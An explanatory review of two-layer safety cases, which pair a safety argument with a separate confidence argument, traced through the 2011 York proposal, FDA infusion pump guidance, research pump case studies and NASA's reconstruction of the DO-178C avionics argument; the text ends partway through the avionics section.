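# Separate safety and confidence arguments in practice: case studies from medical devices, avionics, defence and cars

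## What is a confidence argument, and why separate it from the safety argument?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The company that builds or operates a hazardous system usually writes the safety case, and customers, independent assessors and regulators read it when deciding whether to accept the system. The practice spread after a run of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. It lists rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that now use safety cases. "Assurance case" is the broader term for this kind of argument about any property, so a security case is an assurance case about security.

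For a long time, authors wrote these arguments as ordinary prose. *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, from the University of York, describes the older documents as unclear, hard to understand and poorly structured, though York has an interest here because it invented the replacement. GSN dates from the early 1990s and draws claims, strategies, context and evidence as linked shapes. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN users call a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, a short note on how the claims below it support the claim above. A circle points to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, such as a definition or a list that a claim depends on, and assumptions, which the author states without support.

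A very small safety argument, written out in words instead of boxes, looks like this:

- Claim: the system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Strategy: argue over all hazards.
    - Context: the hazard list.
    - Assumption: the hazard list is complete and correct.
    - Claim: the design keeps hazard 1 under control.
      - Evidence: a test report on hazard 1.
    - Claim: the design keeps hazard 2 under control.
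      - Evidence: a test report on hazard 2.

The diagram only makes the reasoning easy to inspect. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), written by the volunteer Assurance Case Working Group of the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true.

Anyone who accepts the small argument above has to trust a good deal that is not in it, including the test reports. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) lists ways in which software testing can mislead. The test cases may fail to capture the safety requirements, or cover too little of the program. The oracle (whatever decides that a result counts as a pass) may be faulty. Testers may depart from the procedure or test a different version by mistake, and the results may be corrupted before anyone analyses them. The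 safety case should give readers some reason to think that none of this happened, but that is a reason to believe the report and does not make the machine safer.

### The 2011 proposal

Richard Hawkins and Tim Kelly, of the University of York, and John Knight and Patrick Graydon, of the University of Virginia, proposed putting such reasons in a second argument. The safety argument, which Hawkins and others now often call the risk argument, covers how the hazards are controlled. The confidence argument covers why anyone should believe the safety argument. Explicit links join the two, so a reader who doubts one step can go straight to the reasons for that step. The four called the pair an "assured safety argument"; "two-layer argument" is a plainer name.

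In their view, normal practice was to put everything into one argument. The test for including material was "Does this have any possible bearing on the safety of the system?", and nearly everything passes. Arguments grow large and rambling as authors add material just in case, and necessary material also goes missing because nobody notices a gap in an argument that large. Authors who can't tell where the safety argument stops and the confidence argument starts prepare neither properly. It becomes harder to see how a given box relates to any actual hazard, and reviewers have to find the weak points without any help from the structure.

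Hawkins and colleagues offer no survey or sample of safety cases to show how common these faults were. They write from their knowledge of the field and cite Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, which in their view highlighted many of the same problems. The review is good evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but weaker evidence that mixing the two kinds of argument is the cause. One of Haddon-Cave's charges, as Hawkins quotes him, was that the Nimrod case "missed the key dangers", and an author can miss a danger just as easily when the two arguments are separate. Hawkins nevertheless blames the mixing for the lack of focus on risk that Haddon-Cave complained of, and he wrote in 2025 that a single, unified argument was still the most common form.

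The remedy is to restrict the safety argument to material with a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. In practice, every claim in it must be about the system, its parts, or the properties of either. Test reports and other products of the development work may appear only as evidence or context. For example, the argument could claim that the pump stops when it detects a blockage, but not that experienced engineers reviewed the test plan, even if that is true and reassuring.

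The claim about the engineers can go in the confidence argument only if it attaches to an identifiable part of the safety argument, as every claim there must. If the safety argument relies on evidence from the test plan, the engineers' experience is relevant at that point. A general statement that the company employs good people belongs in neither argument.

Hawkins and colleagues expected the separation to give developers clearer direction on what each argument needs, and therefore on what work remains. They also expected reviewers to find it easier to concentrate on the weakly supported parts, and certification officials to have two distinct statements to assess. The paper closes with a brief report of their own preliminary experience, but these benefits are otherwise predictions based on the structure of the method.

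### Where confidence arguments attach

In a safety argument, each link between boxes is an assertion, in addition to what the boxes contain. Hawkins and colleagues mark such a link with a small, named black rectangle and call it an assurance claim point (ACP). The mark means that a confidence argument with that name exists for the link. They distinguish three kinds of assertion.

An asserted inference links a claim to the claims that support it. In the small example, the author asserts that if hazards 1 and 2 are under control, the system is acceptably safe. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, but safety arguments are usually inductive. Their premises only make the conclusion probable, so somebody has to explain why those premises are enough. This is harder than it looks because, as the 2011 paper notes, showing that the overall risk is acceptable is harder than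 showing that each hazard is acceptable on its own.

With asserted context, the author cites a hazard list, a definition or a set of failure modes, and thereby asserts that it is the right one for this system in this environment. Readers need to know whether the document is appropriate here and whether it is trustworthy, meaning free from flaws. In the small example, the author first used an assumption to state that the hazard list is complete and correct, without giving reasons. Hawkins and colleagues redraw the diagram without the assumption and mark a claim point on the link to the hazard list. The author must then give reasons to trust the list, such as an account of how the team searched for hazards.

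The remaining kind, the asserted solution, concerns evidence. If an author cites stress-test results to show that a component can tolerate its operating forces, the confidence argument has to address whether that type of stress testing can support the claim (appropriateness) and whether the testers followed the procedure (integrity). Hawkins and colleagues say that integrity is generally easier to argue than appropriateness. Their template gives each a separate branch so that authors have to address both.

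Ten years later, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added claim points to the official notation in version 3 of the GSN standard. The position of a mark shows which of the two questions it concerns. A mark on the link concerns whether a document is appropriate to the claim, and a mark on the box that cites the document concerns whether the document is trustworthy.

### What a confidence argument has to show

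Hawkins and colleagues picture a sceptical audience, and ask what it would need to believe about any one assertion. Their answer has three parts:

1. There are grounds for thinking the assertion probably true.
2. The author has identified the remaining uncertainties.
3. Those uncertainties are too small to cause concern.

The grounds in a confidence argument tend to be claims about process, such as the quality of the test plan, the development tools and the version control system. The author breaks these claims down, as in a safety argument, and may stop once no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence counts in favour of the claim.

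The paper calls these uncertainties assurance deficits. An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that prevents full confidence in a claim, and filling it could either support the claim or undermine it. For example, suppose a program must always return a value, but no one has analysed its control flow to rule out infinite loops. Nothing yet counts against the program, but an analysis might find a loop, and whoever writes the argument should ask how probable that is. Listing the deficits therefore directs the search for counter-evidence, which otherwise has no natural boundary.

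An author who finds a deficit has four ways to reduce it:

- Change the design, for example by adding a hardware backup where no one can show with enough confidence that the software is safe.
- Change the operation, by limiting the conditions under which people use the system.
- Change the safety argument, perhaps by adding an independent source of evidence.
- Produce more evidence for the confidence argument, such as wider coverage in the software tests.

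Only the last of these is confined to the confidence argument. If the method works as intended, writing the confidence argument will sometimes lead engineers to revise the machine's design, which is possible only if they write it while the design can still change.

Some deficits will always remain, because one can always run another test. For each remaining deficit, the author checks whether significant counter-evidence is likely to exist, and how much the rest of the safety argument would weaken if the assertion turned out to be false (sensitivity). The effort spent on a deficit should reflect the risk it carries, by analogy with the safety principle of reducing risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable.

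Experts make the judgement on both checks. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately keep it qualitative, arguing that, unless the evidence is purely statistical, one has to reason about the sources of doubt before attaching numbers to them. This seems right, but it means that the decisive step, calling a deficit acceptable, depends on the same sort of expert opinion as before. The method adds a written record of that opinion at a known place, where a reviewer can dispute it.

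### The insulin pump example

The 2011 paper works through one extended example, a hypothetical insulin pump. The example therefore illustrates the method but doesn't test it on a real product.

The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The strategy is to argue over five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The argument has four pieces of context: the design documentation, the list of credible hazards, the details of patients and the places where they use the pump, and the definitions of "adequately safe" and "routine use". The strategy and each piece of context have their own claim points.

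Hawkins and colleagues develop the claim point on the design documentation. Every claim in the argument is about "the pump", and the documentation defines the pump. If it describes a slightly different device, the claims below it may all be true of that device but not of the one patients wear. Hawkins and colleagues consider three deficits, two about whether the document is trustworthy and one about whether it is appropriate.

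| Deficit | Is counter-evidence likely? | How sensitive is the safety argument? |
|---|---|---|
| The commercial word processor corrupted the document (trustworthiness) | There are no field reports of faults in the word processor | Low: testing and analysis of the pump as built would reveal a defect in the document |
| The author referred to the wrong version (trustworthiness) | Not worked out in the example | Not worked out in the example |
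| A patient altered the pump, so the document no longer describes it (appropriateness) | Patients are generally responsible, and there are no reports of tampering | Low: the pump's own consistency checks would very probably detect tampering and raise an alarm |

The column on sensitivity has much better answers than the column on absence of reports, because its answers refer to tests and checks that someone could examine. An absence of reports is only as informative as the reporting system behind it, and a patient who has modified a pump has some reason to keep quiet. The paper's template asks for at least one of the two, so an author could write that no one has complained and leave out sensitivity.

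The last entry in the table, that the pump's internal checks would catch tampering, is also awkward because it is a claim about how the pump behaves. Such claims belong in the safety argument, but the authors put this one in the confidence argument in their own example. The boundary between the two arguments is evidently less clear than the entry rule suggests.

Hawkins's 2025 reworking of the pump example suggests as much. He keeps the accuracy of the design document as a matter for a confidence argument, supported by the qualifications of the engineers who wrote it, the reviews and the document management. But he treats alteration by the user as a challenge to the safety argument, and the developers rebut it with pre-release tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. In 2011, use of the pump in ways the user's guide does not describe came under a claim point on the definition of routine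 use. It now goes to a third, operational argument about training and audits once pumps are in service. The 2025 version also omits the allergic reaction from the hazard list at first. Experience with earlier pumps brings it to light, and Hawkins adds both the hazard and a new claim to the safety argument. One would hope for this kind of correction from anyone asked to justify confidence in a hazard list, but the example is invented, so Hawkins decided what there was to discover.

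### How much of the argument to cover

A complete two-layer argument would have a confidence argument for every inference, piece of context and item of evidence, combined into one overall confidence argument. The overall argument raises problems that the individual ones do not. A shortfall in one place may be tolerable because of strength elsewhere, but the overall argument has to include an explicit case for this. Separate lines of argument may also share a hidden weakness, as when two supposedly independent pieces of evidence depend on the same doubtful source.

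The number of claims also grows quickly. Below the top level of the pump example, Hawkins and colleagues expand a single hazard, low blood sugar. They divide it by delivery mode (the steady background infusion, the dose for a meal or correction, and the priming of the pump), and then divide the meal dose into infusions the patient commanded and infusions the patient did not. That fragment alone adds five claim points to the five at the top, before any evidence is cited. Under the template, each item of evidence then adds six more claims, three on trustworthiness and three on appropriateness.

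Some of these points take almost no effort to address. An author might observe that "commanded or uncommanded" covers every possibility. Others deserve more work. The example defines commanded infusions as those that occur at the times and in the amounts the patient requested, but the paper points out that some modern pumps take instructions over Bluetooth. Unless the definition makes clear how to classify an infusion caused by an attack on that connection, the argument may not cover the hazard under either heading.

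The paper says that arguing confidence in every assertion may not be practical for large safety arguments, so authors may have to choose which to cover. It advises starting with the assertions behind the most significant risk reductions and taking care over what to leave out. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which adopted the method, keeps that advice. A complete two-layer argument marks every link, but in a selective one the reader can't tell from the diagram whether the author considered an unmarked link and found it obvious or never considered it.

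## What happened when infusion pump makers were advised to submit a separate confidence argument?

In December 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs, nutrients and other fluids into patients in a controlled way, to submit a safety case for each new or modified pump. It also advised them to argue separately for confidence in only one part of the safety case, the hazard analysis. The submissions are confidential and FDA has published little about how makers responded, so most of the detail comes from two research pump designs, one at the University of Pennsylvania and one at Kansas State University.

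### How safety cases came into pump reviews

Infusion pumps were the subject of 56,000 adverse event reports and 87 recalls from 2005 to 2009, according to *Assurance Cases for Model-based Development of Medical Devices* (Ayoub, Kim and colleagues, 2012). Deaths made up 1% of the reports and serious injuries 34%. FDA's 2014 Federal Register notice listed the most common problems as software error messages, errors in use, broken components, failed batteries and alarms, and pumps that delivered too much or too little. Makers sometimes gave the cause as "unknown", but later analyses traced many of these cases to design problems that better checking during development could have corrected.

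The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University worked with FDA on safety cases before FDA issued its draft guidance in April 2010. *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (SEI, 2009) works through a case for a generic infusion pump. *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (Weinstock, 2011), by one of that report's two writers, gives a timeline from SEI's first contact with FDA, through a joint project and workshops with the trade association AdvaMed, to the draft guidance.

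Pumps of this class reach the US market through a premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after the section of the law. The maker has to show that the new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) justified the extra paperwork of a safety case to the White House budget office. FDA said that makers who modify a pump typically analyse the effects on the subsystem they changed, and that a safety case for the whole pump should also reveal effects elsewhere.

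### What FDA means by a confidence case

In its final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), FDA gives a short list of recommendations that it says come from its experience reviewing safety cases. The first is a "separate argument structure demonstrating the completeness of the hazard analysis process". FDA recommends that makers describe their techniques, procedures and results there, to assure reviewers that the hazards in the safety case are accurate and complete. It adds that people often call this a "confidence case", and it cites the 2011 paper among its background reading.

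FDA's version is much narrower than the one Hawkins and colleagues proposed. In their terms, FDA asks for a confidence argument at only one claim point, the one on the hazard list. FDA wants the main argument to link evidence to claims and "also address the confidence in the sufficiency of the evidence". Makers should also justify the thresholds at which they count a safety control as acceptable, and can do so directly in the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues would move all of this into a separate confidence argument.

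FDA does not explain why it singled out the hazard analysis. A plausible reason is that an argument that goes through the hazards one by one can look complete even when a hazard is missing, since every listed hazard can have a control and good test results. A reviewer can catch the omission only by asking how the maker searched for hazards. Elsewhere in the guidance, FDA names techniques for a thorough search, such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. It also tells makers to consult published literature, customer complaints, recall databases and reports of adverse events on similar pumps. FDA supplies eight tables of example hazards and causes, but warns that makers still have to look for others specific to their own design.

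Those tables list patient tampering as a hazard for the maker to control, so a maker who follows the FDA would address it in the safety argument, whereas the 2011 insulin pump example put it in the confidence argument.

The recommendation still stands. FDA lists the guidance as final, and a note it added in June 2023 updates only the advice on software documentation. The recommendation is not legally binding, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the regulations. They may also present the safety case in any format, so FDA does not ask for GSN or marked claim points.

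### What FDA reported about the submissions

According to an August 2010 trade report, The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says*, FDA thought makers' first attempts at assurance cases had not been particularly successful. The Gray Sheet's *Assurance Cases Are Slowing Down Infusion Pump Submissions, Branch Chief Says* quotes Richard Chapman, head of the responsible review branch at CDRH (FDA's centre for medical devices), as saying that the need to prepare safety cases was slowing submissions.

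FDA also ran a pilot covering 30 submissions from April 2010 to August 2012. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* reports that makers took more days to answer the agency's questions, FDA cleared more pumps, makers withdrew fewer submissions, and FDA's own review time did not change significantly. These results are consistent with Chapman's remark if the extra work fell on the makers rather than the reviewers.

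It is hard to conclude much more from the pilot. FDA gives the direction of each change without figures, and it does not say what it compared the 30 submissions with. It was also trying to improve pumps in other ways at the time. It had written to manufacturers about design faults, held a public workshop, offered to review software before submission, and in November 2011 begun inspecting every registered pump manufacturer. Any of these could have produced better submissions. FDA also does not report separately on submissions that contained a confidence case. Its reviewers recommended one after reading real submissions, which is some evidence that they had felt the lack of one, but FDA does not describe what went wrong without it.

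Chapman's emphasis was slightly different a few months later in *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), which went through the passages of the guidance that matter for evidence. His slides include the sentence about confidence in the sufficiency of the evidence but leave out the one about a separate confidence case. The subject of the talk partly explains the omission, though one might have expected a reviewer who relied heavily on confidence cases to mention them.

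The figures on effort also cover whole safety cases. In its 2014 statement, FDA estimated 112 hours per case, or $7,280 at $65 an hour. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, allowing ten hours for each of the 56 hazards in the draft guidance. Another informally surveyed manufacturers and reported an average of 12.83 person-months, with a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, that average is about 2,050 hours, roughly 18 times FDA's estimate.

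FDA did not raise its figure. It objected that the survey did not specify how many hours made up a month, and that the 560 hours included work that existing design rules already required. In FDA's experience, much of the effort goes into identifying hazards correctly and completely and finding ways to control them. If that is right, FDA's confidence case should take fairly little work for a maker who has done the hazard analysis well, since it mostly explains work already done. Nobody has published a figure that would confirm this.

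FDA told the budget office that it had no plans to tabulate or publish results, and the law protects trade secrets in submissions. Outsiders have seen only a few cases. Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, in *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, had read some industrial assurance cases but could not quote or name them. Manufacturers wrote these cases late in development and regarded them as a "necessary evil" for convincing a certifier. Wassyng and colleagues found that manufacturers gave significant attention to confidence in the evidence, but usually by explaining after the fact why it was good enough, without having set criteria in advance.

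They also recall an early submission whose top claim amounted to "we followed an accepted process". Under the 2011 entry rule, such a claim belongs in the confidence argument, so the makers had in effect submitted a confidence argument with no safety argument for it to support.

One pump developer gives a more favourable account in *From Infusion Pumps to Algorithms*, an opinion piece in MedTech Spectrum. The developer's employer asked for a safety case for an FDA submission in 2017. The developer at first couldn't see what it would add to the design documents, risk files and test reports, but writing it during development changed their mind. The article does not mention a confidence case.

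### The industry guide

Makers who wanted help with the format could use TIR38, a guide from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). FDA staff worked on argument structures for both AAMI's reports and the guidance. The 2015 edition of TIR38 has a chapter on the confidence case directly after the one on generating system and subsystem hazards, a position that fits FDA's narrow use of the term.

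An annex to the 2015 edition reproduces AdvaMed's Infusion Pump Assurance Case (IPAC) template, a ready-made report structure for pump makers. The commenter who surveyed manufacturers for FDA was presumably AdvaMed, since it had developed a template of the same name. It expected the work to take a significant number of hours even with a template designed to keep the burden low.

The current edition is the second, AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019). AAMI describes the safety case as a detailed risk management report that makers should maintain under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The long worked example is "strictly hypothetical", and AAMI does not mention the confidence case in its summary. AAMI also says that the guide helps makers comply with FDA's new premarket "requirements", although FDA calls them recommendations. Makers may well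 see little difference between the two, because FDA also decides whether they can sell the pump.

### A confidence argument for a generic painkiller pump

The Pennsylvania work started from an FDA research project. According to the University of Pennsylvania, FDA researchers had developed a generic model of infusion pumps that describes common hazards, their causes and ways to control them, independently of any particular hardware. One version, called GPCA, covers patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), in which the patient presses a button to receive a dose of painkiller.

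In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, the Pennsylvania group turned FDA's model into working software. They translated the model by hand into timed automata (state machines with clocks) and used the UPPAAL tool to check that the automata met FDA's safety requirements. A second tool generated code from the checked model. The group then wrote the code that connects the program to the hardware, and compared the finished program's behaviour with the model's. This was a research exercise on a realistic system. The group's PRECISE Center offered the resulting safety case as an example to guide makers of real pumps.

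Ayoub and colleagues kept the safety and confidence arguments apart to avoid what they call a "spaghetti argument", which reviewers find hard to evaluate. The safety argument is that the model meets the requirements and code generation preserves this, so the software meets them too. The confidence argument covers whether the tools are trustworthy and whether the engineers applied them properly.

The difficulty is knowing which questions of this sort to ask. Ayoub and colleagues looked for the concepts that had needed a confidence argument in their pump case, and drew them and the relationships between them as a "common characteristics map". *A systematic approach to justifying sufficient confidence in software safety arguments* (2012) presents the method as a way to find weaknesses as well as to justify confidence. An author uses the map as follows:

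1. Take a piece of context or evidence from the safety argument and find the matching entry on the map.
2. Follow the map outwards from that entry, filling in the details for this pump.
3. Check whether this brings in other parts of the safety argument, and repeat the process for them.
4. Turn the completed map into a confidence argument, which will have almost the same shape.
5. Look for branches that do not end in evidence. Each of these is an assurance deficit.

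Suppose the author starts with the UPPAAL results. The map might then lead to the claim that UPPAAL is trustworthy. If the author has nothing to cite for that claim, the branch ends there and readers can see the deficit. This improves on asking an author to think of doubts unaided.

However, the method detects missing evidence but not weak evidence, so a branch that ends in a poor test report looks finished. Lee and Sokolsky (2013) point out in *Understanding Evidence* that two sets of tests can supply the same kind of evidence and still deserve different degrees of confidence, because one covers more of the code. They give this as a reason for separating the two arguments, but someone still has to judge how good each item of evidence is. The map also covers only trustworthiness. Ayoub and colleagues say that appropriateness is similar, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had found it harder to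 argue than trustworthiness.

The most specific deficits that Lee and Sokolsky describe came from translating FDA's safety requirements into logic. Some requirements went through and UPPAAL could check them. Others did not fit:

- A rule about recalculating the remaining amount of drug was at a different level of detail from the model. Lee and Sokolsky regard this as evidence of a problem in the process or in the choice of formal language.
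- A rule that the flow rate must be programmable resisted formal treatment, though engineers could check it informally.
- A rule that the pump must display "a clear indication" was too vague to formalise. Lee and Sokolsky count this as negative evidence about how FDA's researchers had drawn up the requirements.

They also raise the question of whether the requirements are enough to control the hazards. Engineers can trace each hazard to a requirement, but that shows only that the list of requirements is complete. FDA's confidence case would not answer the question either, because it concerns only the completeness and accuracy of the hazards.

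An engineer would have run into these problems during the formal work even without a confidence argument. The confidence argument provides a place to record them, so that a reviewer sees a vague requirement next to the claim that depends on it.

Ayoub and colleagues report that by January 2012 manufacturers were already using some parts of the GPCA work to prepare their FDA submissions, but do not say that the confidence argument was one of those parts.

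### A review of the Open PCA pump

The Pennsylvania group wrote both its safety argument and its confidence argument. In *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015) instead looked for problems in a safety case written by others, for the Open PCA pump, a research design from Kansas State University. The safety part of the case had over 600 elements, including 96 claims, and covered human, software, hardware and mechanical failures.

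They searched for defeaters, meaning specific reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning. Their starting point was a model of argument by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a rule of inference takes the arguer from premises to a conclusion. On this basis they adopted five types of defeater:

- an attack on the evidence
- a direct attack on the claim, usually with counter-evidence
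- an attack on the validity of the rule
- an attack on the way the arguer has used a valid rule
- an attack on whether the rule applies in this situation

The plan was for one person to work down the argument from the top, assigning each defeater to one of these types, and for a second person to check the results independently. Since a determined critic can doubt anything, the reviewer recorded only doubts that seemed credible.

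The review found 127 defeaters. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński say they cannot tell whether this number is high or low, because it was the first review of its kind. The case was also a draft and intentionally incomplete. Some evidence was missing, and the developers had paid little attention to confidence and had rarely explained their rules of inference. We can therefore infer very little from the number about the safety cases that makers submit for real pumps.

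The reviewer started with the list of five types as a checklist but soon found it more efficient to search for defeaters without it, because the types were too general to apply to concrete claims about a pump. Sorting the defeaters into types was also difficult. A situation in which a claim would be false looked like counter-evidence, but closer analysis might show that the fault lay in a rule that did not cover the situation. The efficiency finding is based on one reviewer's experience with one case, without a timed comparison.

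After the review, Jarzębowicz and Wardziński grouped what they had found into a new checklist. The counts below follow from the percentages they published.

| Where the doubt lies | Doubt | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | No stated rule for reaching the conclusion | 4 (3.1%) |
| Inference | Wrong rule | 12 (9.4%) |
| Inference | Rule not sufficiently justified | 12 (9.4%) |
| Inference | Rule incomplete, so premises may be missing | 22 (17.3%) |
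| Inference | Rule ignores a particular situation or counter-evidence | 7 (5.5%) |
| Inference | Rule ignores the way premises affect one another | 6 (4.7%) |
| Premises | Required premise missing | 14 (11.0%) |
| Premises | Superfluous premise with no clear role | 1 (0.8%) |
| Premises | Premise that belongs in the confidence argument | 1 (0.8%) |
| Premises | Unreliable or faulty premise | 20 (15.7%) |
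| Premises | Unclear or unverifiable premise | 20 (15.7%) |
| Context | Required context missing | 6 (4.7%) |
| Context | Wrong context | 2 (1.6%) |

They had built the list from the bottom up and were surprised that its three groups resembled the three types of claim point from 2011. This is modest support for the 2011 classification, but it is not fully independent, because they knew that classification well and describe it earlier in the same paper.

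Half of the defeaters (63) concerned inferences and only 8 concerned context, which includes the hazard list that FDA's separate confidence case deals with. On this pump, at least, most of the credible doubts concerned other parts of the argument. The figures may understate problems with context, because a reviewer working down an argument is perhaps more likely to notice a bad inference than a missing hazard.

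Only one defeater was a premise that belonged in the confidence argument, and only one other was superfluous. This review therefore gives almost no support to Hawkins and colleagues' complaint that mixing the two arguments bloats safety cases. It is a weak test of that complaint, however, because developers who wrote little about confidence had little such material to mix into their safety arguments.

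### What the review changed

The method was to decide whether each defeater was serious enough to need action, and then to change the main argument, add a confidence argument, or leave things as they were. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński worked through a subset of the defeaters that included every type. They resolved some by changing the main argument, for example by making its context more precise, some by adding a confidence argument, and some by doing both. They do not report how many they resolved in each way or how many hours the work took.

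Their main lesson was that writing the confidence argument made them check thoroughly whether the safety case was complete and consistent. This improved the main argument, a benefit that can be overlooked if the confidence argument is seen as an addition to a finished safety case. Hawkins and colleagues had predicted that some deficits would require changes to the safety argument, and that happened here with a safety case other people had written.

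### Claim points or a rationale node

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński accept that the two arguments should be distinct, but they object that claim points make it hard for the reader to see both together. They think this matters because confidence depends on the details of each step. For example, a testing method may work well for one piece of software but be inadequate for another that runs several tasks at once.

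Their alternative uses a box that GSN already has, the justification, in which authors explain why they chose a strategy. A typical justification is general, and an author can reuse it wherever the same kind of claim comes up. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński replace it with a "rationale", which states that these premises justify this claim in this context. The rationale is also the top of a small confidence argument for that one step. In their example, a claim that a software function works correctly depends on tests of the module. In outline, it looks like this:

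- Claim: the software function works correctly.
  - Strategy: argue from module tests that cover the function's requirements.
    - Rationale: these tests justify the claim in this context.
      - Confidence claim: the testing process is reliable, so the report is correct.
      - Confidence claim: the test method is strong enough for this function.
      - Confidence claim: there are no unfixed errors reported by other tests or by users.
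    - Evidence: the module test report.

The last confidence claim concerns whether the function has known, unfixed errors. That is a fact about the pump, so the 2011 entry rule would put the claim in the safety argument. Its placement matters less in practice because the rationale lets the reader see the claim at the relevant step, whichever argument it belongs to.

Jarzębowicz and Wardziński used software called NOR-STA, which can show the main argument alone, the confidence argument alone, or both together. An author who wants a complete, separate confidence argument can still write one and link its claims to the individual rationales. The proposal therefore keeps the two layers but changes how they appear. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński concede that claim points have one advantage over their own notation, because a claim point's position shows which type of doubt it concerns.

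They did not test whether readers understand one notation better than the other. Both worked at Gdańsk University of Technology, where NOR-STA originated, and were affiliated with Argevide, a company in this field, so they had an interest in a solution that depends on a software tool. Readers can easily check the objection by opening any argument with claim points and trying to read the two layers side by side. How much it matters to a reviewer probably depends on the size of the case. In a case of 600 elements, showing both layers for every step would bring back some of the clutter that Hawkins and colleagues wanted to remove, unless the reader can switch one layer off.

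## What did applying the two layers to avionics software show?

Developers of software for commercial aircraft can get approval without writing a safety argument. They show the regulator that they have met the objectives in a guidance document, DO-178C, which mostly leaves out why meeting those objectives is enough. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers at NASA worked out what those reasons must be and set them out as a main argument and a separate confidence argument. Their project, Explicate '78, did not involve the software of any particular aircraft, so it can show how well the two layers fit an existing set of rules, but not whether a two-layer argument helps get an aircraft approved.

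### What DO-178C asks for

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, both standards bodies, jointly developed DO-178C. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the project's final report to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), dates the first edition to 1982 and a complete rewrite to 1992. The current edition, an update to that rewrite, came out in 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. Its stated purpose is to help developers produce software that does its job with "a level of confidence in safety that complies with airworthiness requirements". That phrase combines safety and confidence, which the 2011 proposal separates.

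Before the software developers start, a separate safety assessment assigns the software a level according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. At Level A the effect could be catastrophic, at Level D it would be minor, and Level E software has no objectives to meet. The objectives get more demanding towards Level A. They include that the software requirements comply with the system requirements and that the tests have exercised every statement in the program. Developers record their evidence in standard documents called data items.

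DO-178C sets objectives more than methods, although many people treat it as the typical prescriptive standard. It describes activities that would meet each objective, but developers may substitute others if the certification authority agrees.

The main thing DO-178C lacks is reasons for its rules. A companion document, DO-248C, has a rationale section, but it explains very little in places. Holloway's 2012 paper, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, examined the rules on how much of a program the tests must reach. For Level C software, the tests must reach every statement, and the only explanation in the rationale is that the committee "deemed" this satisfactory. For anything that counts as ordinary software engineering, the rationale refers readers to the public literature.

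Michael Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, thought the guidance had worked well up to then. He worried that nobody could say exactly why, which made it hard to predict whether it would keep working.

### How NASA rebuilt the argument

A team at the MITRE Corporation had tried something similar, turning the previous edition, DO-178B, into an assurance case chapter by chapter. The case's top claim was, in effect, that the developer had taken DO-178B into account. This is a conformance argument, meaning an argument that someone has met a standard. Holloway wanted the underlying argument for why meeting the standard gives you acceptable software.

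Holloway and Graydon set themselves three rules. They used the wording of the guidance wherever they could, they did not guess at reasons the committee had not given, and they finished writing the argument before judging its quality.

The project adopted the split into two layers during its first year. In *Making the Implicit Explicit* (2013), Holloway assessed the idea from the 2011 paper and gave it "a definite yes". DO-178C mixes objectives about the finished software with objectives about the process of making it, and most of them seemed to fit naturally into one layer or the other. Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the final report with Holloway, was one of the four people who had proposed the split, so the project was not an independent test of the idea.

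In the final version, the argument for Level D software looks like this in outline:

- Claim: the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for Level D.
  - Strategy: argue that the software is correct with respect to the requirements that the aircraft system places on it.
    - Assumption: those system requirements are valid, and sufficient for safety.
    - Claim: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements.
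    - Claim: the executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
    - Confidence argument, attached to the strategy: the evidence is good enough to justify confidence in the correctness of the software.
      - Claim: planning was adequate.
      - Claim: the checks on the verification results were sufficient.
      - Claim: control over versions and changes was adequate.
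      - Claim: quality assurance was adequate.
      - Claim: liaison with the certification authority was adequate.

High-level requirements are the software team's statement of what the program must do, and the executable code is the program as it runs on the aircraft's computer.

No hazard appears in the main argument. The top claim is about safety, but everything under it is about correctness. Holloway had already explained in 2012 why this can work. If the system requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe enough. When developers add a requirement that does not come from the system requirements, they have to send it to the people doing the safety assessment.

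The insulin pump's safety argument was organized around hazards. For avionics software, the separate safety assessment of the aircraft handles hazards, outside both layers. The FDA's question of whether the hazard list is complete also belongs to that assessment.

### One objective in both layers

Objective A-3.1 (row 1 of table A-3 in DO-178C) appears in both arguments. The objective is "High-level requirements comply with system requirements". For example, if the system requirements include a warning that must sound within two seconds of a pressure drop, the software team's high-level requirements must include that warning and time limit.

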